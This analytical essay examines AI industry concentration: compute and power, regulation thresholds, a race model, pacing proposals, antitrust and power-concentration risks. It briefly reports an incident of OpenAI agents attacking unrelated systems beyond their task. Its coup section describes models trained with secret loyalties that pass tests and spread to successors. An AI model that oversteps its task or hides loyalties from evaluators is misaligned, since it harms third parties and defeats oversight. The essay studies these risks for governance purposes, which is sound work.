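Money and computing are not enough, however. At the end of 2025, Meta's AI lab had about as much computing as Anthropic, but its best model was 22 points behind the leader, compared with 5 for Anthropic's. Meta had by then begun offering top researchers enormous pay packages, and by August 2026 its best model was about 7 points behind. The new researchers probably helped, but Meta was also giving its AI lab more computing, so the two effects are hard to separate.

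Scores also follow estimated training compute only loosely. The table combines the operations listed by Epoch AI with the scores used above. The last column converts those operations to power at the earlier rate of 45 MW of H100s for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations. It shows the scale of each run, not the power the developer actually used.

| Model | Developer | Release | Score | Operations | Equivalent power |
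|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 147 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 225 MW |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 30 MW |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 146 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 MW |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 148 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 MW |

GPT-5 scored three points higher than Grok 4 with less than a seventh of the training operations. Four months after Grok 4, Kimi K2 Thinking scored within a point of it with less than a hundredth of its training operations. Epoch AI calls its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but the Grok 4 figure would have to be more than a hundred times too high to erase the gap with Kimi K2 Thinking.

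The comparison favors Moonshot in some ways. The operation counts exclude failed experiments, and a later entrant can learn from what the leaders have published. Epoch AI also reports some evidence that developers tune open-weight models, such as these two Kimi models, more heavily than closed ones to do well on tests.

Open-weight models have stayed close to the frontier overall, with a lag that seems to be four to seven months. According to Epoch AI, the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points between January and the spring of 2026, though at 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months. On a separate cybersecurity index, Mantell and Stewart put the lag at six to seven months in October.

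These developers show that a company can follow the frontier without gigawatts, but not that it can lead. No open-weight or Chinese model has held the top score since 2023. Leading requires large-scale experiments whose results nobody has published yet, and extra power helps most with these.

Well-funded start-ups have had a harder time than the best Chinese developers. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, released its first models in July 2026. The better one scored 150, the same as GPT-5 eleven months earlier and 12 points below the leader. The company uses none of the six largest sites, so it reached that level without the gigawatt sites of its biggest competitors. It is too early to tell whether it can catch up.

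A newcomer can also acquire skill more easily than a grid connection, because researchers can change jobs and successful methods tend to leak. The newcomers most likely to reach the frontier are therefore those that already have the skill and can find a way to pay for much more computing.

### What happens when there is less left to rent?

So far, the leaders have been able to grow partly by taking over computing that others owned. OpenAI and Anthropic probably had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025, which left a lot for them to rent. Epoch AI illustrates how quickly that could change. Suppose the two companies have 20 percent of the total and quadruple their computing every year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

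share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

It doubles when (4/3)ᵗ = 2, so t = ln 2 ÷ ln (4/3) ≈ 2.4 years. The table sets the world's starting total to 100.

| Years | World total | Top two | Everyone else | Share of the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 220 | 27% |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 580 | 36% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 1,420 | 47% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 2,980 | 63% |
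| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 3,820 | 84% |

Everyone else's computing grows 2.75-fold in the first year but only 1.3-fold in the fifth. Newcomers would have to share that small increase with social media companies, scientists and every smaller developer. After about five and a half years, the two leaders would own or rent all the computing, so their growth would have to slow before then.

Power needs make a slowdown likely even sooner. If chips' work per watt keeps growing 1.34-fold each year, quadrupling computing each year would roughly triple the power required. The two companies' combined 3.3 GW at the end of 2025 would become 30 GW after two years and 90 GW, or about 12 percent of 2025 US peak demand, after three. Epoch AI adds that once the leaders have used up the slack, fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its spending each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

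Anthropic's forecast is more modest. It would go from 1.4 GW at the end of 2025 to just over 15 GW in 2028, multiplying its power by about 2.2 and its computing by about 3 each year. That computing growth would only match the growth of the world's total in the illustration. Most of Anthropic's gain in share would come in 2026, when it hoped to reach 5 GW. The top two may therefore take much longer than two and a half years to double their share, unless they sign more contracts or the rest of the industry slows down.

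Power would matter more once the leaders use most of the world's computing capacity. In 2026, Anthropic could get 300 MW within a month because a rival had built more than it needed. With little left to rent, a developer could grow only as fast as new chips and newly connected sites became available, and money would do little to shorten the wait. Companies with room to expand at sites that already have power would then have an advantage, because others could not easily rent such capacity. A company in SpaceX's position would also have more reason to keep its capacity for itself, because its rivals would have nowhere else to rent.

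## Does a smaller field make AI easier to oversee?

A smaller field makes oversight easier by giving governments fewer companies to inspect. It helps much less with detecting dangerous training, because a 45 MW site can train some of the leading models of 2026 and is easy to miss. Even a few rivals find it hard to slow down together. The four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours in September 2026, but nearly three months later they had no common limit and faced a lawsuit over the idea.

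### Five to ten companies to inspect

Belfield (2024) argued in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that regulators can concentrate on five to ten very large companies because frontier training relies on "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure". The AI supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one. Each type of equipment on the international list of nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

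Belfield proposes that oversight tighten in stages. At first, developers would notify the government of large training runs. Later, they would have to show that a run was acceptably safe before starting it. The largest data centers would report how they use their chips, and inspectors would check the reports. One method is to send puzzles to randomly chosen chips, because a late response may mean that a chip is being used for an unreported run. Regulators could eventually block the release of models that fail independent tests, and companies that refused to take part could lose access to the newest chips.

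Close supervision is easier with few companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, as some banks do for their supervisors. The evaluators would examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Anthropic committed to this on its own and has since begun working with such evaluators. Few people have the skills for this job, so a government could staff it at five companies much sooner than at fifty.

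### Laws for large developers

Several laws and one voluntary accord already apply mainly to the largest developers. The table relies on The Paypers and the law firm Morrison Foerster for the state laws, and on Reuters for the accord.

| Rule | Who it covers | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days | In force |
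| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Pay for an independent audit every year from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Assess risks, report serious incidents | In force |
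| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 | Voluntary |

California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations may already be too high. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took fewer operations than that, counting both pretraining and post-training, as SB 53 does. Most of those models would therefore not count as frontier models under the law. Anthropic still has to publish a safety framework if it has trained even one larger model, but a competitor that stayed below the threshold would not.

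### The dispute over 10²⁵ operations

Anthropic has called for federal safety rules that start at 10²⁵ operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on November 30 that this threshold is about a hundredth of the 10²⁷ operations he associates with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He argued that the rules would burden smaller firms and independent developers, while rich companies could easily absorb the cost.

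Sacks has a point about small developers. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 4.5 MW of H100s for 90 days, which would cost about $14 million to rent at 2024 prices. If complying with the rules cost $1 million, it would add 7 percent to the cost of that run, but only about 0.01 percent to what Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports approvingly in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants states to remain free to go further than federal law, so small developers might also face several sets of rules.

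His comparison with leading models looks weaker since Anthropic's disclosure four days later. If some leading models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the proposed threshold is less than a factor of ten below their training compute. The threshold would probably also miss some strong models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which scored almost as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.

A revenue test like California's would exempt most small companies, whatever the threshold. But it would also exempt a start-up that had raised billions of dollars and had no customers yet.

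### What is visible from outside?

Gigawatt sites are very hard to hide. Epoch AI could tell from satellite images which of Huawei's buildings at Horinger were running. A government can also ask utilities, turbine makers and permit offices who has requested a gigawatt.

But counting buildings does not reveal what a company trains inside them. The same chips can serve customers one day and train a new model the next, with no change visible in satellite images. On December 4, Anthropic published results for three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that the November model was markedly more capable than Anthropic's best public one. Outsiders could see many of the data centers, but they learned these results only because Anthropic chose to publish them.

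Dean and Larsen propose a disclosure scheme that would give outsiders more information:

1. Each company logs every job on its chips, including how long it ran, who started it, and which code and data it used.
2. The company sorts the jobs by whether they help make models more capable, and estimates how much capacity sat idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as having little effect on capabilities.
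4. An independent auditor checks the report.

They concede that the basic version could not withstand determined cheating, and estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. For a company with 1.4 GW, that is 84 MW, enough for almost two 10²⁶-operation runs at once on H100s or three on GB200s. They worry most about mislabelled research and companies using outside computers that the logs don't cover.

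Dean and Larsen also consider how to limit such rules to frontier companies. Auditing only five or so companies would be cheaper and would spare start-ups. But those companies used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If chips took three months to install, about 9.6 million H100-equivalents were running elsewhere, enough in principle for 300 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

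### Strong models from small sites

Belfield warned that his case for oversight would be much weaker if better algorithms or distributed training reduced the need for giant sites. He thought a training run in 2030 might take 2 × 10²⁹ operations and 5 GW. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that some leading models of 2026 took less than 1/2,000 as many operations. A regulator that watched only gigawatt sites would miss any developer that trained such a model on 27 to 45 MW.

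backslashN calls this "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing. One such proposal, Plan A, would make new training methods public on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to use them. If much smaller clusters are enough, publishing the methods would help secret projects. Another LessWrong user replied that a pause could then not last as long as the plan's designers had hoped.

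Nesov says that whether a smaller field makes AI easier to oversee depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that methods discovered since Anthropic trained Fable 5.0 make training about three times as efficient. He estimates that matching that model would still take 10²⁶ operations, and that matching its successors would take more. But another threefold improvement would reduce the power needed to match Fable 5.0 to about 15 MW of H100s.

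A secret developer would also need to run experiments. If these took ten times as many operations as the final training run, a 45 MW site would need about two and a half years to complete them, though the developer could save much of that time by copying published or stolen methods. It would also need 32,000 H100s or the equivalent, and a purchase that size would be hard to hide from the few companies that sell such chips. Getting them secretly could still be possible, since by Epoch AI's median estimate, enough chips were smuggled into China through 2025 for about 20 such runs at once.

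Oversight that focuses on large sites works best for companies at the frontier, because they need gigawatts for research and customers. It is much less reliable for a company or state willing to stay about a year behind.

### A model of the race

Fewer competitors might also feel less pressure to skip safety precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI:

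- Each team has a level of skill, c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI is a success with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so a team does not care who wins when e is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

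The value of μ determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 4, the most skilled team can be up to four points ahead of the least skilled, while dropping all precautions gains a team only one point.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things change:

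- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's victory is worth s(1 − e), so the team gains the difference, se, each time it wins instead of a rival. The expected gain is εse/μ.
- If it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, it is now more likely to cause a disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

Teams keep cutting precautions until the gain no longer exceeds the loss. At that point se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), and the chance of disaster is

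1 − μ/(en).

Every team chooses complete safety if μ is at least en, the level of enmity (e) multiplied by the number of teams (n). Enmity and the number of teams appear in the formula only as this product, so halving either one reduces the danger by the same amount.

Armstrong and colleagues compare races between two teams with races between five. They also analyse races in which teams know their own skill or everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when enmity is 0.5.

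| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 4 | Five teams, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own skill | 56% | 72% | 5% | 4% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

Adding teams matters little when skill is much more important than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill. With μ at 4, going from two teams to five even reduces the danger slightly, because only unskilled teams take big risks and an unskilled team is unlikely to win against four others. But if everyone's skill is public, five teams are more than twice as dangerous as two, because the top two are likely to be closer in skill.

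In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the case in which nobody knows anyone's skill. Developers now know a lot more because they can test each other's released models, though not the internal ones. If companies published more about their progress, as some have proposed, the field would move further toward public information. That change would raise the danger for two teams from 5 to 12 percent with μ at 4, but lower it from 56 to 42 percent with μ at 1.

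Nobody has measured μ or e for real companies, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also leaves out a lot that could change the result:

- It has a single race with one winner, whereas developers release new models every few months and can learn from smaller accidents.
- It has no regulators, lawsuits or customers. Precautions only slow a team down, although a safer model might also sell better.
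- Teams do not make agreements, even though Armstrong and colleagues recommend agreements and mergers as ways to reduce the danger.
- Enmity stays the same however many teams there are. Two companies fighting over one market might be more hostile than five.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

In 2026, leaders of the top AI companies proposed agreements of this kind. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other on September 12. Amodei had argued that AI was starting to build its own successors faster than people could learn to control them. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task.

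| Proposal | Who would have to act | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | Companies in democratic countries, and later governments including authoritarian ones | Limits on the rate of progress, without a specific metric |
| Pachocki, November 22 | Frontier developers | Perplexity and other measurements |
| Amodei, November 30 | US lawmakers | Risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators and a speed limit on AI improving itself |
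| Kaplan, December 4 | Frontier developers | Perplexity, plus three measures of what finished models can do |

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), made the most specific proposal. His main measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model better predicts text it has not seen. Developers would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until they reached a safety milestone, such as a better way to monitor how models reason. He expects further transformative capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70. If he uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a model at that level gives the correct next token a probability of about 50 percent on average.

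Developers would have to revise such limits often. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would take about seven weeks at the newer rate, compared with eleven months at the older one.

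Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a passage equally well, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the second has a 23 percent lower score per token, so it would reach a common limit first despite being no better. Measuring per character would solve this, but the companies would also have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

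Kaplan welcomed the idea of a limit on perplexity but listed three drawbacks, summarised in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The first is that perplexity doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same perplexity, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 has a lower perplexity than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

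Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its model's perplexity look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly but could still do dangerous things. His third objection is that companies would shift effort to reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend.

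Kaplan would therefore also track how capable models are once their training is complete, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers but harder to define. A company could also deliberately test its models badly, so outside evaluators would need to run or check the tests.

### What competition law says

An agreement between AI companies to slow down could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business under this section on September 18, 2026, six days after the companies endorsed a slower pace. The consumers allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, which harmed people who pay for AI subscriptions (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says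 Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

The complaint uses only public statements and press reports. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would not wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief said it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint cites these statements as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. It does not allege that their safety concerns are fake.

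The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and public support for the same idea from several chief executives may not be enough. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one that companies could adopt "individually", which would be easier to defend in court. But a company that isn't bound by an agreement can drop its limit when a rival pulls ahead.

Congress could grant an antitrust exemption, but critics distrust the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for one a ruse. Companies allowed to coordinate on safety could also use their meetings to keep prices high or newcomers out. Having fewer companies makes it easier for them to agree on safety limits, but also to form a cartel.

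Setting the limit by law would avoid much of this problem, because companies would not need to agree with each other. Amodei moved toward this approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines federal legislation. The White House accord is a weaker alternative because it is voluntary and does not cover Chinese developers or the many smaller developers. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Altman argued that the companies had agreed under the accord to establish safety standards and that discussing perplexity would further that goal.

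### Few companies can still race

The field was already small when progress sped up in 2026. In August, only two developers were within five points of the top score on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI's perplexity was falling seven times as fast as before. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes the industry as a handful of companies in an outright race for customers and investors. He also notes that Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic was winning. A leader has more to gain from a slower race than a company trying to catch up does, so even four companies may disagree about when to slow down.

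Companies also have to worry about developers outside the agreement. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months. If Chinese companies kept their pace, an American pause of much more than seven months would let them take the lead. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, and that this probably requires an international agreement.

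Nobody has yet worked out how to enforce even a domestic limit. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) warns that if supporters don't develop workable definitions and enforcement now, policymakers will adopt a flawed version later. A limit on new gigawatt connections would be one of the easiest to enforce, because utilities already know who has applied. But it would let companies train new models at their existing sites while stopping newcomers from building their own.

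## Does a smaller field put too much power in too few hands?

Having only a few frontier developers could give too much power to those companies, or to a government that controls them. There are four main dangers:

- A company with market power can charge too much or refuse to serve a competitor.
- One flaw or outage can stop thousands of organisations that depend on the same system.
- Companies can use political influence to weaken the rules that restrain them.
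- A small group can seize power by using AI for work that soldiers and officials would refuse to do.

Having more developers would help most to keep prices down and prevent a monopoly on the strongest AI. It would help less to prevent failures that hit several models at once, because rival models often run on the same chips and clouds.

### Why AI favours large companies

Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that the cost of making a model pushes the industry toward a few companies. A developer pays for training once, pays a smaller sum to adapt the model to each use, and pays little for each answer. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens for GPT-4o's output, probably close to what it cost to produce.

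A developer with both of those costs would spend an average of $23 per million tokens if it sold 10 trillion tokens, including $13 for training. If it sold 100 trillion, the average would fall to $11.30. It can also spread the training cost over many markets by selling the same model for coding, copyediting and health advice.

Rising costs add to this advantage. Spending on computing for frontier models had been roughly tripling each year. In the standard Cournot model used earlier, where firms compete by choosing how much to produce, a market that can just support ten firms would support five after one year of such cost growth and two after a second year, if demand stayed the same. If demand grew as fast as costs, the market could still support ten. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether demand or costs will grow faster.

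Newcomers kept entering the field. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached third place on a popular ranking within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI still had far more users and revenue, partly because people tend to stay with a product they know.

Korinek and Vipra worry that AI could end up like digital platforms, where companies lost money for years until the one or two that remained earned monopoly profits. Network effects, one cause of that outcome, are weaker in AI, since a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join. But AI has a feedback loop that platforms lacked, because a developer with a better internal model can use it to build the next one sooner. That developer's lead will keep growing unless further progress gets much harder.

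The gap between prices and the cost of serving customers has also widened. In 2024, observers thought the leading developers barely covered that cost. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was more than five times what it spent on computing to serve customers. This does not prove market power, because the same revenue has to pay for research and new models, and because computing was scarce. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration is an unreliable measure of market power, partly because efficient firms also win customers.

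### When the supplier is also a rival

Many AI developers have close ties to the companies that supply their computing, and these ties can lower prices. Suppose customers buy 1 − P units at price P, production costs nothing, and a monopoly supplier rents computing to a monopoly developer. The supplier charges 0.50 per unit, and the developer adds its own markup and charges 0.75. If they merge, their most profitable price is 0.50, so customers pay less and the merged company earns more than the two did separately.

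The merged company could stop renting computing capacity to other developers, or offer them worse terms. Microsoft began developing models to compete with OpenAI's while it was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could use this position to strangle OpenAI. OpenAI has since rented from Oracle and others, which weakens the threat.

Companies can gain similar influence without a merger. In 2024, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection, a small AI developer, and paid $650 million for a licence to its technology. OpenAI asked investors in its October 2024 funding round, including Nvidia, not to invest in its rivals.

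### What competition authorities did

US and British authorities examined cloud companies' stakes in AI developers in 2025 but did not make any company sell its stake. In January, the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies received financial stakes and some rights to be consulted or to restrict the developers' other dealings, and the developers had to spend much of the invested money on their investors' clouds. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder to switch clouds, give investors sensitive information and limit other developers' access to computing, but did not conclude that the deals were illegal.

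In March 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided it could not review the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership as a merger. British merger law applies when a company gains a new level of control over another. The authority found that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained a higher level of control. In July, a separate inquiry found that competition in cloud computing was not working well and recommended that the authority consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft.

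In a case about Google's search monopoly, the US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. It dropped this demand in March 2025 because a ban might have unintended consequences in a fast-changing field, and asked for advance notice of future investments instead. Money from cloud companies makes AI developers dependent on them, but there might be fewer developers without it.

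In 2026 the French regulator extended the inquiry to electricity and land, which a cloud company can use to hold back a rival even if it owns no shares in that rival.

### Could a powered site be an essential facility?

Competition law sometimes makes a monopolist share an "essential facility", such as the only bridge into a town, with its competitors. In a well-known 1973 case, the US Supreme Court ruled that Otter Tail, a power company in the Midwest, had broken the law by refusing to carry other suppliers' electricity over its lines to towns that wanted to run their own utilities.

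A newcomer that could not rent a powered data center would have a weaker case. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), a US appeals court set four conditions:

1. A monopolist controls the facility. Google, the largest owner, had only about a quarter of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.
2. A competitor cannot reasonably duplicate it. The wait of six years or more in central Ohio supports this claim, but a newcomer could build elsewhere or generate its own power.
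3. The monopolist refuses access. A landlord that offers space at the high market price has not clearly refused.
4. The monopolist could provide access. Many sites are full or promised to tenants, so the owner would have to break a contract to make room.

The Supreme Court made claims under the essential facilities doctrine harder to win in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). It said it had never recognized the doctrine and that courts should reject such claims where a regulator can already order access. Regulators have a lot of power over utilities' lines, and Korinek and Vipra note that the Federal Power Act bans undue preference between customers. That ban may help a newcomer that wants a grid connection, but not one that wants to rent space in a private data center.

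European law may be slightly more favourable. Under the *Bronner* judgment (1998), access must be indispensable, the refusal must be likely to eliminate all competition, and there must be no objective justification for it. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's highest court dropped the first requirement for platforms that a dominant company built for others to use. A cloud company builds data centers partly to rent them out, so this rule might apply to it, but the newcomer would still have to prove that the company was dominant.

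A single powered site is therefore unlikely to qualify in either place. The claim would be stronger against a company that held most of the available capacity, had some to spare, and cut off a tenant once it became a serious rival.

### When everyone depends on the same system

Suppose 100 hospitals use AI, and each system has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. On average, one hospital a day loses its system. If the hospitals use 100 independent systems, the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in a million. If they all share one system, all 100 lose it at the same time three or four times a year, so no hospital can take another's patients.

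With four independent developers, the chance that all four fail on the same day is one in 100 million. But Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that models that look like alternatives may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. If all four run on one cloud that fails 1 percent of the time, the hospitals' chance of losing all four at once rises to about 1 percent.

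A single software fault has already disrupted many organisations at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers that all ran its software, disrupting airlines and hospitals around the world.

Very large sites also concentrate physical risk. Amazon's New Carlisle site has about a fifth of the capacity that Anthropic was on course to have by the end of 2026. A fire or power failure there could affect a large part of Anthropic's service at once. Spreading capacity over more sites would reduce this risk even if the number of developers stayed the same.

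Having few developers could also make accidents less likely but larger. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that a company facing less competition may take more account of safety risks because it is under less pressure to release products quickly. They also warn that a flaw in a widely used model could spread through the economy.

### Influence over the rules

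Large companies have more to gain from lobbying. If a weaker rule is worth $1 billion to an industry of four equal companies, each gains $250 million, so any one of them could profitably spend $50 million to get it. In an industry of 40 equal companies, each would gain only $25 million, so they would have to organise a joint campaign. The companies in a small field also employ most of the people who understand the technology, which leaves lawmakers with few independent experts to consult.

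*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studied six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Leach argues that they promoted particular forms of regulation and dismissed others as infeasible or even anti-American. She thinks early hearings matter because choices about a new technology become harder to change once companies have invested and people have formed habits.

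The hearings show who had the chance to persuade the senators, but it is harder to show that the witnesses changed any law.

Companies that need gigawatts can also influence governments through their choice of where to build. Marciniak notes that a few very large customers can shape a region's electricity planning while remaining free to build elsewhere. A state that wants the investment may then offer cheaper power or looser rules. The companies do not always succeed. Ohio's regulator rejected the settlement that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had signed, and in 2026 voters in several places approved limits on data centers.

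### How AI could help someone seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the most detailed argument about coups in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They start from the fact that a coup needs people. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to carry out orders, and enough refusals can stop the attempt. If AI could do the same work, the leaders would need far fewer people to agree. The paper describes three ways this could happen:

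- A head of state could deploy military and government AI that is openly loyal to them personally instead of to the law.
- Someone inside a developer could train a model with a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally in tests but serves that person when it matters. If models help build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, perhaps to systems that an army later buys.
- A small group could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

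To stage a coup, plotters don't need AI to replace a whole army, which it cannot yet do. Small forces have succeeded when other units stayed out of the way, and AI could help with planning, surveillance and persuasion before it is able to fight.

Gigawatts matter most for exclusive access. If a model uses 450 billion parameters for each token, and serving it uses chips a quarter as efficiently as training does, a gigawatt of GB200 chips could run about 2.6 million copies, each writing 50 tokens a second. A 45 MW site with H100s could run about 70,000 at that speed. A newcomer with only the smaller site would have far fewer copies to defend computer networks or check what a rival was doing, even if its model were equally good.

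The number of developers affects the three routes differently. Exclusive access becomes much harder to get if several companies have similar models and sell them widely. Openly loyal AI depends more on what the law lets a government buy. More developers could even make such AI easier to obtain, because a president whom one company turned down could ask another.

A smaller field could make undetected secret loyalties more or less likely, because each additional developer is another place where someone could create one, but also another company that might discover it. The table shows the chance that at least one secret loyalty goes unnoticed. It assumes a 2 percent chance at each developer that someone there creates one, and that each rival has the same independent chance of finding it. The numbers are illustrative.

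| Developers | Each rival finds 10% | Each rival finds 30% | Each rival finds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 6.4% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 7.5% | 0.8% | 0.04% |

Five developers are safer than one only if each rival has at least about a one-in-three chance of finding a secret loyalty in another's model. Today rivals can test each other's released models but not internal ones, which could be the most dangerous. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing models for secret loyalties, training them to refuse to help with coups, and giving several institutions access to the strongest capabilities. These measures would help with any number of developers.

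### One Western project or several?

Some people have proposed merging Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive work a person can. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, compares this with keeping several projects. It concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but calls this conclusion very uncertain.

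Supporters of a merger argue that it would stop Western companies from racing each other. Forethought replies that teams inside one project could still compete, and that regulation could slow development even with several projects. Competition can also improve safety when companies examine each other's systems or publish safety research to look responsible.

A merger's effect on competition with China is harder to predict. At the end of 2025, the five leading American developers together had about 6.4 million H100-equivalents, more than three times as many as the largest, Google DeepMind, had alone. Pooling this computing power might increase the American lead and leave more time for a pause before a dangerous step. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and bureaucracy could slow the merged American project. The US government would also find a pause harder to defend if it had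 justified the merger as a way to beat China.

A single project would have fewer systems to secure and could get more help from intelligence agencies. But it would be a more valuable target, so other states would try harder to steal its models. A very large project might also employ as many people who could leak secrets as several smaller ones combined. Forethought points out that the government could instead provide strong security to several companies, or require them to have it.

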